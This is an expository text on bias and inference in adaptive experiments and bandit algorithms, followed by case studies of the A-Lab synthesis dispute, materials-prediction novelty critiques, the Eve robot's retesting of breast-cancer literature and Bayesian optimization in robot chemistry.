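In the example, the same three results give a downward bias of 0.14 for an option named in advance and an upward bias of 0.28 for the leader. Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo (2019), in *Are sample means in multi-armed bandits positively or negatively biased?*, explain the difference by separating three decisions. Sampling more from options that look good lowers the expected average of an option named in advance. Stopping the experiment sooner when results are good raises it. Reporting an option because its results are good also raises its expected average, which is the winner's curse. They call the title of Nie and colleagues' 2018 paper misleading for practitioners, because its theorem covers only an option and a stopping time fixed in advance. Nie and colleagues discuss the winner's curse at the end of their paper, but the warning matters for anyone who expects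 a bandit algorithm to understate how good its winner is.

Shin and colleagues also give a formula for an option named in advance:

bias = −Cov(average, number of tries) / E(number of tries).

If an option's average tends to be higher when it gets more tries, as in the example, the covariance is positive and the bias is negative. Stopping early on good results reverses both signs. Suppose an experimenter alternates between two options and stops at the first success of option 1, whose true success rate is 50%. An early success then means fewer tries, and option 1's expected success rate in the data is 69%.

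A common website test alternates between two versions and stops once the new one is far enough ahead. Shin and colleagues show that this overestimates the new version and underestimates the old one, which exaggerates the difference. A valid stopping boundary may still keep the false positive rate at the intended level, but it doesn't make the estimates unbiased.

When all three decisions depend on the data, the net bias can be positive or negative, and researchers have to work it out for each algorithm. Shin and colleagues analyzed lil'UCB, a UCB algorithm that searches for the best option and stops when it has tried one far more often than the others. Its estimate for the option it reports is too high on average, regardless of how many options there are or how their results are distributed.

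### How fast the bias fades

Wang, Chen and Lu (2026), in *Sharp Characterization of Bias in Post-Bandit Inference*, calculated the size of the bias for UCB algorithms in long experiments. It matters most when several options tie for best. With two tied options under UCB1 and noise with a standard deviation of 1, their formula gives a bias of about

−1 / (2√(2 log T))

standard errors after T rounds. This is −0.12 after 10,000 rounds and still −0.095 after a million. If one option is uniquely best, its own bias is much smaller.

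A larger exploration bonus reduces the bias because it makes the algorithm react less to small differences between averages, but it also increases regret. With this bias, a one-sided test gives too many false positives when it checks whether a tied option falls below a benchmark, and too few when it checks whether the option exceeds it. Wang and colleagues found that these errors largely cancel in a two-sided test.

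Thompson sampling behaves less predictably when options are equally good. In *Stable Thompson Sampling*, Halder, Pan and Khamaru (2025) simulated 10,000 experiments, each with two identical options and 10,000 rounds. Across experiments, the first option's share of rounds was spread almost evenly between 0 and 100%. The errors of the averages did not follow a bell curve, and ordinary confidence intervals contained the true means less often than they should.

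### False positives with ordinary tests

Rafferty and colleagues measured what happens when researchers analyse data from a bandit algorithm as if they came from an ordinary experiment. They simulated experiments comparing two versions of a lesson, running 500 for each combination of settings, and applied t-tests or chi-squared tests at the 5% level. When the versions were equally good, the tests gave a false positive in 5.0% of experiments with equal assignment and in 9.4% of those with Thompson sampling. The algorithm can largely stop assigning one version early, and that version's low average can then look like evidence of a difference.

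Power fell as well, because few students received the version that looked worse. With enough students for 80% power under equal assignment, Thompson sampling had a power of 57% for yes/no outcomes and 49% for numerical scores. Doubling the number of students raised these figures to 79% and 69%. Effects were also overestimated. A true difference of 0.2 standard deviations was estimated at 0.30 on average, even when experiments without a significant result were included.

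In simulations where the two versions had true success rates of 65% and 35%, the average estimate for the worse version was still 28% after 968 students. The estimate for the better version was close to the truth, so a school that only wanted to know how well its chosen version worked would have got a fairly accurate answer.

Students benefited from Thompson sampling. In the longest simulations, it gave 2.1% of them the worse version of the lesson, compared with 14% under the usual practice of running a short experiment with equal groups and changing the lesson only after a significant result.

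The false positive rate rose much further when stronger students tended to arrive later, and ordinary tests then found a non-existent difference in up to 95% of the simulated experiments. A version that did well early by chance received more of the later, stronger students, which raised its average and brought it still more students. If stronger students came first, the false positive rate fell, because the leading version's average then tended to decline and the algorithm switched versions more often. Students who put off their homework may well differ from those who start early, so this kind of change in ability over time is a realistic danger in online courses.

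### Weighting by the chance of selection

The usual corrections require the software to record, for every user, the probability e with which it chose that user's option at that moment. Inverse-probability weighting divides each outcome by e, so a result that had a 10% chance of being collected counts ten times. The estimate for an option is the sum of its weighted outcomes divided by T, the total number of users. It is unbiased because T is fixed in advance and each user's expected contribution to the sum is the option's true mean, whatever happened earlier. The ordinary average divides by the number of users who received the option, which depends on chance.

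Weighting also removes the bias from drift in the earlier example of a useless treatment, in a trial whose later patients had better prospects. The raw totals showed survival of 66% on the new treatment and 47% on standard care. The odds of receiving the new treatment were 50% for the first 100 patients and 90% for the next 100, so the weighted estimates are

new treatment: (20/0.5 + 72/0.9) / 200 = 60%,

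standard care: (20/0.5 + 8/0.1) / 200 = 60%.

But the weights can add a lot of noise. Suppose the third try in the two-option example goes to the leader with 90% probability and to the other option with 10%. An analyst estimates an option's mean by averaging its first result with the weighted result of the third try, which counts as zero if the other option got it. This estimate is unbiased but has a variance of about 1.64. The first result alone is also unbiased and has a variance of only 1.

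Nie and colleagues simulated the ε-greedy algorithm and found that inverse-probability weighting had a mean squared error 2.4 to 4 times that of the ordinary average. They also tried holding out data. At each step they took two results, using one to steer the algorithm and the other only for estimation. This removed the bias but usually increased the error slightly, because the estimate used only half the data.

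The amount of noise also depends on luck. In the example, the weighted third result has a variance of 1.1 if the option is leading and 10 if it is trailing. Across many experiments, some estimates are precise and others very imprecise, so together they do not follow the bell curve that ordinary confidence intervals assume.

Hadad and colleagues solve this with a second set of weights, h, applied to the weighted outcomes. In the simplest version, h is proportional to √e, where e is the option's selection probability. A result from an option that had a 10% chance of being selected then counts about 3.2 times instead of ten, and every round contributes the same amount to the variance, whichever option is ahead. They also use predictions from earlier results to reduce the noise. The estimate has a small bias in short experiments, but with enough data its errors follow a bell curve even if the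 selection probabilities never converge.

This method requires the algorithm to keep a minimum probability of selecting each option. That minimum may shrink over time, but no faster than t^(−α) for some α below 1, where t is the round number. If an algorithm abandons an option after a handful of tries, it leaves too little data for any weighting to correct. The minimum can be very small. In simulations with three options and 100,000 rounds, Hadad and colleagues used a minimum probability of t^(−0.7)/3, and when the differences between options were large, the worst one received only about 50 tries.

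Ordinary intervals contained the true value far too rarely in these simulations when the options were equal or nearly equal. The intervals with adaptive weights had roughly the right coverage. Hadad and colleagues also tested confidence sequences, which are intervals that stay valid no matter how often the experimenter checks the results or what rule selects the options. They use the same mathematics as e-values. They were often wider than necessary, and they require a known limit on how variable the outcomes are.

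### Methods from 2025 and 2026

Weighting doesn't work for greedy or UCB algorithms, because at each step they choose one option with probability 1 and the others with probability 0. In *Simulation-Based Inference for Adaptive Experiments*, Cho, Bibaut and Kallus (2025) instead simulate the whole experiment many times. To test whether an option's true mean is 0, for example, they set it to 0, generate artificial outcomes and let the original algorithm choose among the options. They then check whether the option's average in the actual experiment is unusual compared with its simulated averages. This resembles the randomization test for clinical trials, but the outcomes come from a fitted model instead of staying fixed.

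The simulation also needs values for the other options' means, and using their observed averages can produce too many false positives. Cho and colleagues therefore set these means somewhat higher than the observed averages. The tested option then gets fewer of the simulated tries, so its average varies more and the test becomes more cautious. The method controls the false positive rate in large experiments, and its intervals were up to 50% narrower than those of existing methods.

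Halder and colleagues modify Thompson sampling to draw from wider distributions, which keeps it from committing by chance to one of several equally good options. In a test with four options, two of them tied for best, they multiplied the variance of these distributions by about ten, and ordinary confidence intervals then had close to their stated coverage. The modified algorithm tries inferior options more often, and its guaranteed limit on regret is higher by up to roughly the same factor. Their proof covers outcomes with normally distributed noise and at most two options tied for best, but they note that Yan and Zhong have since proved the result for any number of options.

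Researchers sometimes want to know how well the algorithm itself performs. In *Bandit Simulation for Average Reward Inference*, Praharaj, Chang and colleagues (2026) fit a simulator to the data and use it to estimate the average outcome under a given algorithm, with an interval that accounts for uncertainty in the simulator. A company could use this to check whether a bandit algorithm reliably beats a fixed choice.

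Contextual bandits, which are algorithms that take account of each user's characteristics, usually rely on a model of how those characteristics affect the outcome. *Statistical Inference for Misspecified Contextual Bandits* (2026) shows that if the model is wrong, popular algorithms such as LinUCB may never settle on a stable way of assigning users, which can undermine the later analysis.

Studies of adaptive designs don't always check how reliable the designs' results are. *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs* (Song, Williams and colleagues, 2026) reviews 36 such studies in health. Among the studies where each property was relevant, 23 of 32 had measured false positive rates, but only eight of 35 had measured the bias of the estimates and five of 12 the coverage of their intervals.

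### The Bayesian reply

Many Bayesians object that these corrections address a problem that their own analysis doesn't have. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a distribution of plausible values for the true means, and updates it according to how probable each value makes the data. The probability of a complete record is a product over all rounds:

P(record | true means) = ∏ P(choice | earlier record) × P(outcome | option chosen, true means).

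The choice probabilities do not depend on the true means, so they cancel when the analyst compares possible values of those means, as the urn's odds did in the Michigan trial. The probability of stopping also cancels if the stopping rule uses only the record. The analyst can therefore ignore how the algorithm selected the options and when it stopped in this comparison.

The two-option example confirms this if the prior is right. Suppose each true mean comes from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the analyst uses that curve as the prior. In expectation, the leader's ordinary average is then 0.60, but its true mean is only 0.40. The Bayesian estimate divides the sum of the leader's two results by three instead of two, which gives 0.40. This removes the winner's curse without the analyst needing to know how the leader was chosen.

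If both true means are always 0, the same prior is too wide, and the leader's Bayesian estimate averages 0.19. With a flat prior, which treats all values as equally plausible, the estimate equals the ordinary average, so it does not correct for selection and the bias returns to 0.28.

Bayesian analysis with a flat prior also fails to control false positives under optional stopping. For a comparison of two averages with known noise, declaring an effect when the probability of its direction passes 97.5% uses the same threshold as a two-sided test at p < 0.05. In Patra and Jha's reading-app simulation, this rule would have declared an effect in about 38% of the trials of a useless app, just as the repeated p-values did. Rafferty and colleagues also found in simulations that, when two lessons were equally good, Thompson sampling pushed the Bayesian probability that one was better towards 0 or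 1 more often than equal assignment did.

Neither result contradicts the Bayesian argument, which is about average accuracy across many experiments. If the prior matches the range of effects that experimenters study, conclusions with a stated probability of 97.5% will be right 97.5% of the time on average across those experiments. This doesn't limit the false positive rate, which is how often the analysis finds an effect in experiments where none exists. A regulator who wants such a limit has to check it separately, for example by simulation.

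The cancellation also depends on complete data. If a company deletes runs with poor results, the chance that a run survives depends on the true means, so it no longer cancels. The analyst would have to model the deletions, which is difficult without knowing how many there were. Complete records also aren't enough if the model omits something important. The drift in Rafferty and colleagues' simulations would distort the results of an analysis that ignores when students arrived, much as it distorted those of the ordinary tests.

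One Bayesian measure, the Bayes factor, can limit false positives. It divides the probability of the data, averaged over a range of possible effects, by the probability of the data if there is no effect. If the no-effect hypothesis fully specifies how the outcomes vary, the average Bayes factor under that hypothesis is 1. The Bayes factor is then an e-value, and declaring an effect only when it reaches 20 keeps the false positive rate at or below 5%, whatever the selector does. This holds for any range of effects fixed in advance, so a badly chosen range reduces power but does not raise the false positive rate above 5%.

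## The A-Lab: a robot laboratory that chose and judged its own syntheses

At the A-Lab, a robot laboratory in Berkeley that makes inorganic powders, software chose the recipes and also judged whether they had worked. A bandit algorithm that chooses what each user sees has no such judgment to make, because the user either clicks or doesn't. *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) reported that the A-Lab had made 41 new compounds from a list of 58 targets in 17 days. Other chemists soon disputed nearly all of them. In 2026 *Nature* published a correction that lowers the count and explains that "new" did not have to mean new to science.

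### How the loop worked

The A-Lab team took its targets from the Materials Project, a public database of computed crystal structures. A compound in it counts as stable, or "on the convex hull", if no mixture of other compounds with the same overall composition has a lower energy. The team selected compounds that were on the hull or within 10 millielectronvolts (meV) per atom of it, and that the database marked as theoretical, meaning they had no entry in the Inorganic Crystal Structure Database (ICSD) of known structures. The team also cross-checked them against a similar database from Google DeepMind.

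The team then removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a large collection of published syntheses, which left 432 candidates. Of these, 146 were predicted to be stable in air, and the final targets were those with readily available ingredients. People therefore chose the targets with the help of a screening program, and the selector chose recipes for them.

For each target, a model trained on 33,343 published procedures proposed up to five sets of starting powders, based on similar known materials. A second model proposed the heating temperature. Robots weighed and mixed the powders, heated them for four hours, ground the product and measured its X-ray diffraction pattern.

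The A-Lab used two programs to judge each synthesis from the X-ray pattern of its product. A crystal scatters X-rays most strongly at angles that depend on the spacing of its atoms, so its pattern is a series of peaks, and a mixture's pattern contains the overlapping peaks of everything in it. A neural network compared each pattern with simulated patterns of known compounds and of the target, and estimated how much of each the sample contained. Another program checked this estimate by Rietveld refinement, which adjusts a proposed structure until its calculated pattern matches the measured one as closely as possible.

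The search for a target ended if the target made up more than half of a sample. If none of the first recipes reached that yield, an active-learning program called ARROWS3 took over. The program is based on the assumption that solid powders react two at a time. It first repeats a failed recipe at a temperature 300 °C lower to identify which intermediate compounds form, then raises the temperature in steps of 100 °C. It stores each reaction it identifies in a database and looks for starting powders that avoid intermediates that leave little energy to drive the final step.

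The synthesis of CaFe₂P₂O₉ shows the method at its best. The first route passed through two phosphates whose reaction to form the target would release only 8 meV per atom. ARROWS3 found starting powders that formed a different intermediate, which released 77 meV per atom in the last step, and the yield rose by about 70%.

The A-Lab tested 353 recipes, and about 30% produced their targets. By the corrected count, 30 of the 36 successful targets were made with recipes based on the literature and six needed active learning, so most of the reported successes did not depend on adaptive selection.

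### The critique

Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, re-examined all 43 claimed compounds, including two that the A-Lab team had made with human help after the automated run. In seven of the 43, the target made up less than half of the sample. Leeman and colleagues found at least one error in the analysis of 35 of the other 36.

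| Error | Compounds affected, of 36 |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the data very poorly, often missing strong peaks | 18 |
| The structure used in the fit differs from the predicted one | 8 |
| The predicted structure is ordered, but nothing shows that the product was | 24 |
| The compound was identified correctly but was already known | 3 |

The third error concerns disorder in crystals. In an ordered crystal, each element has its own sites in a repeating arrangement. In a disordered one, two or more elements share the same sites at random. The predicted structure of MgTi₂NiO₆ has magnesium and nickel on separate sites, while in a known compound of the same composition they share sites. The calculated diffraction patterns of the two structures have peaks at the same angles, with only slightly different heights. A good fit to the ordered structure is therefore almost no evidence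 for it over the disordered one. Leeman and colleagues fitted the measured pattern adequately with the known compound and 2% nickel oxide.

In some cases, the diffraction pattern could show whether a product was the ordered compound. Ordered Mg₃NiO₄ should give an extra peak near 21°, but the data show none. The A-Lab team had instead fitted a disordered structure, which Leeman and colleagues identify as a solid solution of magnesium oxide and nickel oxide that chemists have studied for years. Five other products were most likely disordered compounds, related to the pigment Naples yellow, that chemists had reported in the 1980s.

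The databases contain so many ordered structures because the standard calculations place whole atoms on definite sites and assume absolute zero. In a furnace, entropy favours disorder. If two elements mix evenly and at random on a site, the entropy lowers the free energy by kT ln 2 per site, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At 1,000 °C this is about 76 meV. Two of the ten atoms in MgTi₂NiO₆ are on such sites, so the reduction averages about 15 meV per atom. To be the stable form at that temperature, the ordered structure would have to be at least that much lower in energy than the disordered one.

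Leeman and colleagues accepted three of the 58 targets as correctly made, a success rate of 5%. Other researchers had reported all three between 2021 and 2023, so by their count the A-Lab had discovered nothing new. One of the three was CaFe₂P₂O₉, the main example used to show active learning and the only compound for which they found no significant problem in the analysis. Their own analysis was limited because they had to reconstruct the data from published graphs, and they did not claim that their alternative fits were definitive.

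A later study, *Navigating Order-(Dis)order Family Trees via Group-Subgroup Transitions* (Yamazaki, Huang and colleagues, 2026), supports Leeman and colleagues on disorder. It presents a program that takes an ordered structure, works out which more symmetrical, disordered structures it could derive from, and looks for these "parents" in the ICSD. Of 35 phases that the A-Lab had reported as successes, 22 have a previously reported disordered parent. In 16 cases the program found the same parent as Leeman and colleagues, and in three it found one that they had suspected but not identified. The remaining three involve a kind of disorder that the program does not cover. However, a known parent is only a rival explanation, and diffraction data or another measurement is needed to decide which structure was in the sample.

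### The correction and the authors' case

In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues report that they removed one compound, Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because they had mistakenly included it in the training data. This reduced the number of successes from 41 to 40 and the number of targets from 58 to 57. They also re-analysed the diffraction patterns by hand, confirming the platform's conclusion for 36 of the 40 successes and finding the other four inconclusive. Leaving out those four gives 36 successes from 57 targets, or 63%. *Nature* had reviewers assess the re-analysis after publication.

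The authors write that their claims about novelty were "subject to misinterpretation". By "new", they meant new to the prediction platform, whether or not other scientists already knew of the materials. The paper's title now has "inorganic materials" instead of "novel materials".

| Count | Successes | What counts as a success |
|---|---|---|
| Original paper | 41 of 58 | The software found the target, and the authors called it new |
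| Szymanski and colleagues, correction | 36 of 57 | Manual analysis confirms the target, ordered or partly disordered |
| Leeman and colleagues | 3 of 58 | The predicted compound formed, even if others had recently reported it |
| Leeman and colleagues, stricter count | 0 of 58 | The predicted compound formed, and nobody had reported it before |

The A-Lab team uses the broader definition because, according to its corrected paper, the calculations cannot represent a site shared by fractions of atoms, so a database will list an ordered version even of a compound that forms with some disorder. The team therefore accepts a disordered product if it keeps the target's crystal structure and overall composition. The team also says that in each of the 36 cases it could fit the pattern satisfactorily only by including the target, although many samples contained prominent by-products. Chemistry World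 reports that the group's leader, Gerbrand Ceder, had already posted more data in December 2023 to support the syntheses. The group has also presented the system as a quick way to show that a substance can be made, with human chemists improving and studying the substance afterwards.

This is a reasonable definition for testing whether a robot can make a compound for which it has no recipe. That test depends much more on whether the compound was in the recipe models' training data than on whether a chemist had ever made it. The definition also explains a good part of the gap between 36 and three. But the two sides still disagree about whether the samples with poor fits contained the target in any form.

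The corrected paper also still claims that the success rate shows how effectively calculations can identify compounds that can be made, but the definition supports this claim less well. If chemists have been making the disordered version since the 1980s, making it again is a weak test of a calculation about the ordered one. Leeman and colleagues also argue that the two versions are not interchangeable, because order affects properties such as magnetism and catalytic activity.

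### Where the errors came from

The selector caused few of the disputed claims. One exception was Zn₂Cr₃FeO₈, because the recipe model's training data included the compound, which gave the model an unfair advantage in making it. The selector's other known failures were mostly missed opportunities, which make the laboratory less productive but do not put false discoveries into the literature. By the corrected count, the A-Lab failed to make 17 targets, 11 of them because the reactions were too slow. ARROWS3 could not choose longer heating or a second grinding. When the researchers reground samples by hand and heated them to higher temperatures, they obtained two more targets.

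The automated analysis produced the poor fits and the four inconclusive identifications. Leeman and colleagues trace the problem to one-sided testing, in which the analysis checked for agreement with the target but did not properly check whether known compounds explained the pattern just as well. A single score for the quality of a fit cannot settle this, because a small missing peak may hardly change the score and still rule out the proposed structure, while an impurity peak of the same size may be unimportant.

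Most of the claims about ordered structures failed for a different reason. Even flawless judging would have passed many of the disordered products, because the rules counted them as successes. People also set the rule for novelty, which took a compound's absence from the databases as a sign that it was new. The definition of success was loose in another way, since the headline count included seven samples that were less than half target compound and had not met the loop's own threshold for stopping.

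### How a lenient judge misleads the loop

When the analysis used to judge a synthesis also determines the next experiment, a false success can end the search too early as well as inflate the total. Ba₂ZrSnO₆ was one of 36 compounds recorded as making up more than half of their samples. Leeman and colleagues fitted its pattern with leftover starting materials and two known compounds. Only one of those compounds, at 21% of the sample, had the target's composition. If this fit is right, the search for a better recipe should have continued.

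Repeated attempts make this worse. Suppose the judge wrongly accepts 5% of samples that contain too little of the target. The A-Lab tested about six recipes per target on average. If the judge's errors were independent, a target that no recipe can produce would have a 1 − 0.95⁶ ≈ 26% chance of being accepted within six attempts. This is the same problem as with the 20 useless treatments, except that the search stops at the first false positive. The errors may also be strongly correlated. If a known compound has nearly the same pattern as the target, the judge may accept it every time, and repeating the scan with the same software won't expose the mistake.

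A wrong reading can also affect later choices. ARROWS3 uses its database of reactions for every target, and it drops a recipe without further tests if it leads to intermediates that have already failed. This can cut the number of recipes to test by up to 80%. But if the lab has misidentified an intermediate, the program may rule out a good recipe and never collect the data that would correct the error. A bandit algorithm that abandons an option after a few unlucky results has the same weakness.

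The damage could spread further if researchers train new prediction models on the results. Yamazaki and colleagues warn that a discovery system that mistakes known phases for new ones "corrupts its own reward". Materials databases already contain human errors. Zhang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *New Crystal Structures Hide in Plain Sight*, found that chemists had assigned the wrong structure to LuNiSn₄, and that the Materials Project lists several related compounds with the same incorrect structure.

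There is no direct evidence that errors compounded in this way during the A-Lab's 17 days. Szymanski and colleagues say the software was generally reliable at identifying the main substance in a sample, which guided the search. But their manual re-analysis came after the experiments, so it could correct the published count but not the choices the loop had already made.

A higher success rate would not be enough to tell whether such a loop had improved. *Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of laboratories run by AI, separates three questions: whether the machine carried out the intended experiment, whether the result usefully informed the next choice, and whether the record supports the claim. A single reward combines all three, so a laboratory can raise its output without improving its evidence. To check whether the record supports the claim, Leeman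 and colleagues recommend fitting rival structures, including disordered ones, and measuring the product's chemical composition as well as its diffraction pattern.

### GNoME and MatterGen

Researchers also dispute the novelty of predicted compounds that no one has yet made. Google DeepMind's GNoME project, whose database the A-Lab team used as a cross-check, announced 2.2 million new crystal structures in 2023 and listed 384,870 of them as stable. Cheetham and Seshadri (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Driving Materials Discovery*, found "scant evidence" of compounds that were at once novel, credible and useful. They picked ten of the stable entries at random and matched every one to a structure in the ICSD, usually a more symmetrical one. Many entries seemed new only because of an unlikely ordering of nearly identical metals, such as terbium and samarium. More than 18,000 contained promethium,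 actinium or protactinium, radioactive elements available only in minute quantities.

The two chemists thought the method produced credible compositions, and they expected the list to include some truly new compounds. Yamazaki and colleagues found a known disordered parent for only 0.73% of a sample of 50,000 stable GNoME structures, compared with 60% of the A-Lab phases. But their program can find a parent only if somebody has already reported it, and GNoME includes many combinations of elements that nobody has tried. The A-Lab favoured air-stable compounds with readily available ingredients, which probably steered it towards chemistry that people had already explored.

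MatterGen, a Microsoft model that generates crystal structures, had the same problem in its main demonstration. It proposed an ordered compound, TaCr₂O₆, but the laboratory synthesis produced a disordered version. *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* argues that the disordered version was a known compound in MatterGen's training data. This case may not be typical of the model's output. Yamazaki and colleagues generated 10,000 structures with each of several models. For models trained on a standard dataset, between 3% and 14% of the structures had a known disordered parent, and MatterGen's share was 7%. These figures are also minimums, for the same reason as the GNoME figure.

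MatterGen can also miss new structures. Zhang and colleagues discovered a previously unreported type of crystal structure in GdNiSn₄ through ordinary exploratory synthesis. Given the chemical formula, neither MatterGen nor another leading model generated the right structure within the number of attempts the researchers allowed.

### Experimental tests with a stricter judge

In *Experimental Evaluation of High-Throughput Structure Predictions*, Di Gianluca, Grossmann and colleagues (2026) tried to make 34 compounds that public databases list as stable or nearly so. They melted the elements together in an electric arc and examined the products by X-ray diffraction. Their software added a disordered version of every ordered structure to the list of possible explanations, and the researchers made the final identifications themselves.

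| Outcome | Compounds, of 34 |
|---|---|
| An ordered structure that a database predicts to be stable, or another ordered form of the same compound | 8 |
| A disordered parent of the predicted structure | 10 |
| Some other disordered mixture | 1 |
| Several separate substances | 11 |
| Not the predicted structure, but otherwise unresolved | 4 |

Only three of the eight, GdPt₂Ge, TiPt₅Si and ZrPt₅Si, were ordered compounds with entirely unreported compositions. Three others were already known, but the researchers found the relevant papers only in a second, more thorough search. One of these was in the ICSD even though the Materials Project marked it as theoretical, the label the A-Lab team had used to pick its targets. Checking novelty against a database can therefore fail even when people do it.

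The result is better than the critics' count for the A-Lab, but the two rates are not directly comparable because the laboratories used different methods on different kinds of compounds. Results from other tests that Di Gianluca and colleagues cite vary widely. One group made none of its 15 predicted sulfides and selenides. Another made seven of 16 database targets, but six of the seven were reportedly already known. A third, led by Gautier, made 15 of 16 in the predicted ordered form by staying within one well-understood chemical family.

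Di Gianluca and colleagues also looked for properties that separated their successes from their failures. Eleven of the 34 targets lay below the hull in one of the databases, had a predicted chance of disorder under 20%, and had a structure that calculations predicted would hold together. All eight successes were among these 11. The researchers found this combination using the same 34 outcomes, so a success rate of eight in 11 is probably optimistic for new targets, and they call for tests on many more compounds. Results from Gautier's group give the rule some independent support, because the group's compounds also had large computed margins of stability and mostly a low predicted chance of disorder.

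## Robot laboratories that repeat experiments

The dispute over the A-Lab was mostly about how to read diffraction patterns it had already recorded. Another way to check a result is to run the experiment again. Robots should be good at this, since they can follow the same script hundreds of times without skipping a step. But an experiment can give the same result every time in one laboratory and a different one elsewhere. *Testing the reproducibility and robustness of the cancer biology literature by robot* (Roper, Abdel-Rehim and colleagues, 2022) calls a result repeatable if the same laboratory gets it again under identical conditions, reproducible if other laboratories get it under similar conditions, and robust if it holds under a wide range of conditions.

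Their robot, Eve, came from a project that began with a machine called Adam. King, who helped to build Adam, describes it in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge through its own cycles of hypothesis and experiment. Adam chose and ran experiments to distinguish between competing hypotheses about yeast genes, then revised the probability of each hypothesis. According to *Data science for the scientific life cycle*, it identified genes for "orphan" enzymes, whose genes biologists had not known. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) adds that people had engineered Adam's model of the organism, tests, search space and hardware in advance.

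Eve is a robot designed to look for drugs. It can screen more than 10,000 compounds a day. *Cheaper faster drug development validated by the repositioning of drugs* describes a separate mode for confirming promising compounds, in which Eve tests each one several times at different doses.

### Eve and the breast-cancer literature

Roper and colleagues used Eve to retest published statements that a particular drug raises or lowers the activity of a particular gene. Text-mining software extracted 35,925 such statements from 12,260 papers on breast cancer. The researchers kept statements whose gene was in two computer models of the disease and whose drug was easy to buy, then narrowed the list to cancer drugs and dietary supplements, which left 74 statements. These are not a random sample, so the results don't give a replication rate for the whole literature. Eve did not choose the experiments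 in this study. The statements came from earlier papers and were tested on new data, so the same results were not used both to select a statement and to test it.

Two teams ran closely related protocols on Eve, months apart, using two breast-cancer cell lines, MCF7 and MDA-MB-231. They judged each result with a sign test, which counts how many measurements went up and how many went down. If a drug has no effect, the probability that six out of six measurements move in the same direction is 2 × (1/2)⁶ = 0.031, which is the p-value for that result.

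| Outcome | Statements |
|---|---|
| Tested | 74 |
| Repeatable: a significant change, in either direction, for at least one team in one cell line | 43 |
| Reproducible: a change in the published direction, in the original cell line | 6 |
| Robust: published for MCF7 and confirmed in MDA-MB-231 | 4 |
| Robust: published for other cells and confirmed in either line | 12 |

The last three rows add up to the 22 successes that Roper and colleagues report. One statement, that the drug SAHA lowers the activity of the gene CCND1, appears in two of these rows, so there are 21 different statements.

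The standard for "repeatable" is lenient. Each statement had up to four chances to pass, and four independent tests at the 5% level produce at least one false positive about 19% of the time (1 − 0.95⁴). Chance could therefore account for up to 14 of the 74 statements passing, well short of the 43 that did. However, each team pooled three repeat experiments, while the smallest p-values require at least 15 measurements. The test therefore treated measurements from the same experiment as independent, even though an error in one experiment could shift all of its measurements together. Two statements that the papers never made, but that the text-mining software had mistakenly attributed to them, also passed. Roper and colleagues call these serendipitous discoveries, but they may also show how easy the test was to pass.

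In 13 of the repeatable cases, Eve found a change in the opposite direction to the one human readers had found in the paper. Guessing the direction at random in 34 cases would give at least 21 agreements about 11% of the time, so the overall match with the literature is only weakly better than chance. The mismatches don't show that the papers were wrong, because many of the papers used other cells, some measured proteins instead of gene activity, and Roper and colleagues acknowledge that their own experiments may contain errors.

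The agreement between the teams is also limited. The published table shows significant results from both teams for only two of the 43 statements, but most of the other entries are blank, so the table gives no rate of disagreement. One of the two is the effect of SAHA on CCND1, which matches the literature. The other concerns the drug etoposide and the gene for p53, where both teams found a decrease in both cell lines but the text-mined statement predicted an increase. A human reader then found that the source paper was about a variant of p53, so one of Eve's two most consistent results came from testing a claim the paper did not make.

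The 74 tests took about 18 months. Roper and colleagues estimate that testing the remaining statements would take five years and cost about $10 million, or $278 per statement. They compare this with a manual replication project that cost $52,574 per paper, but researchers in that project repeated the main results of whole papers and corresponded with their authors.

### How a robot chemist chooses the next mixture

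Laboratories that use earlier results to choose the next experiment often do so with Bayesian optimization. This method combines a statistical model, which predicts the results of untested recipes, with a rule for picking the next trial from those predictions. Burger, Maffettone and colleagues (2020) used it in *A mobile robotic chemist* to search for mixtures that produce hydrogen from water under light. Their robot drove between the instruments in a Liverpool laboratory for eight days and ran 688 experiments, varying ten ingredients.

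The search starts with a few measured recipes. A model fitted to them gives each untested recipe a predicted result μ and an uncertainty σ. The model assumes that similar recipes behave similarly, so σ is greatest for recipes least like those already tested. A selection rule then chooses the next recipe by balancing high μ against high σ. The laboratory runs that recipe, adds the result to the data, refits the model and chooses again. Burger and colleagues did this in batches of 16 samples.

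A common rule is expected improvement, which compares each candidate with the incumbent, the best result so far. If the incumbent scored f*, the expected improvement is

(μ − f*) Φ(z) + σ φ(z), with z = (μ − f*)/σ,

where Φ and φ again describe the bell curve. Other rules add a multiple of σ to the prediction, as upper-confidence-bound bandits do, or use only the probability of beating the incumbent. Suppose the incumbent scored 10 and there are two candidates.

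| Candidate | Prediction and uncertainty | μ + 2σ | Chance of improvement | Expected improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 ± 1 | 12 | 50% | 0.40 |
| B | 9 ± 3 | 15 | 37% | 0.76 |

A greedy rule picks A because its predicted value is higher, and a rule based on the chance of improvement also picks A. The other two rules pick B because it might turn out to be much better.

Burger and colleagues ran their search 100 times on a computer, with noise added to every result, to check that it did not depend on a lucky start. The search needed 161 experiments on average to find a mixture within 5% of the best. These virtual experiments used a model fitted to the robot's data, so they tested the search method but could not reveal errors in the measurements.

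### Why the best result tends to fall

The best of many noisy measurements tends to come out lower when a laboratory repeats it, an effect called the winner's curse. Suppose a laboratory tests 100 unrelated recipes once each, and both the recipes' true quality and the measurement noise have a standard deviation of 1. The highest measurement averages 3.55 above the recipes' mean quality, but a repeat test of the same recipe averages only 1.77 above it.

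Repeats use up tests that could have gone to new recipes. Whether this is worthwhile depends on the noise.

| How the laboratory spends 100 tests | Winner's measured quality | Winner's true quality | True quality with half the noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 recipes, once each | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.24 |
| 50 recipes, twice each | 2.75 | 1.84 | 2.12 |
| 25 recipes, four times each | 2.20 | 1.76 | 1.91 |

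With the higher noise, testing 50 recipes twice finds a slightly better winner and halves the exaggeration. With half the noise, trying more recipes is better. *Improving Adaptive Seamless Designs through Bayesian optimization* (2021) recommends choosing the recipe with the best model estimate, which draws on neighbouring results, instead of the one with the best single measurement, and then evaluating that recipe independently.

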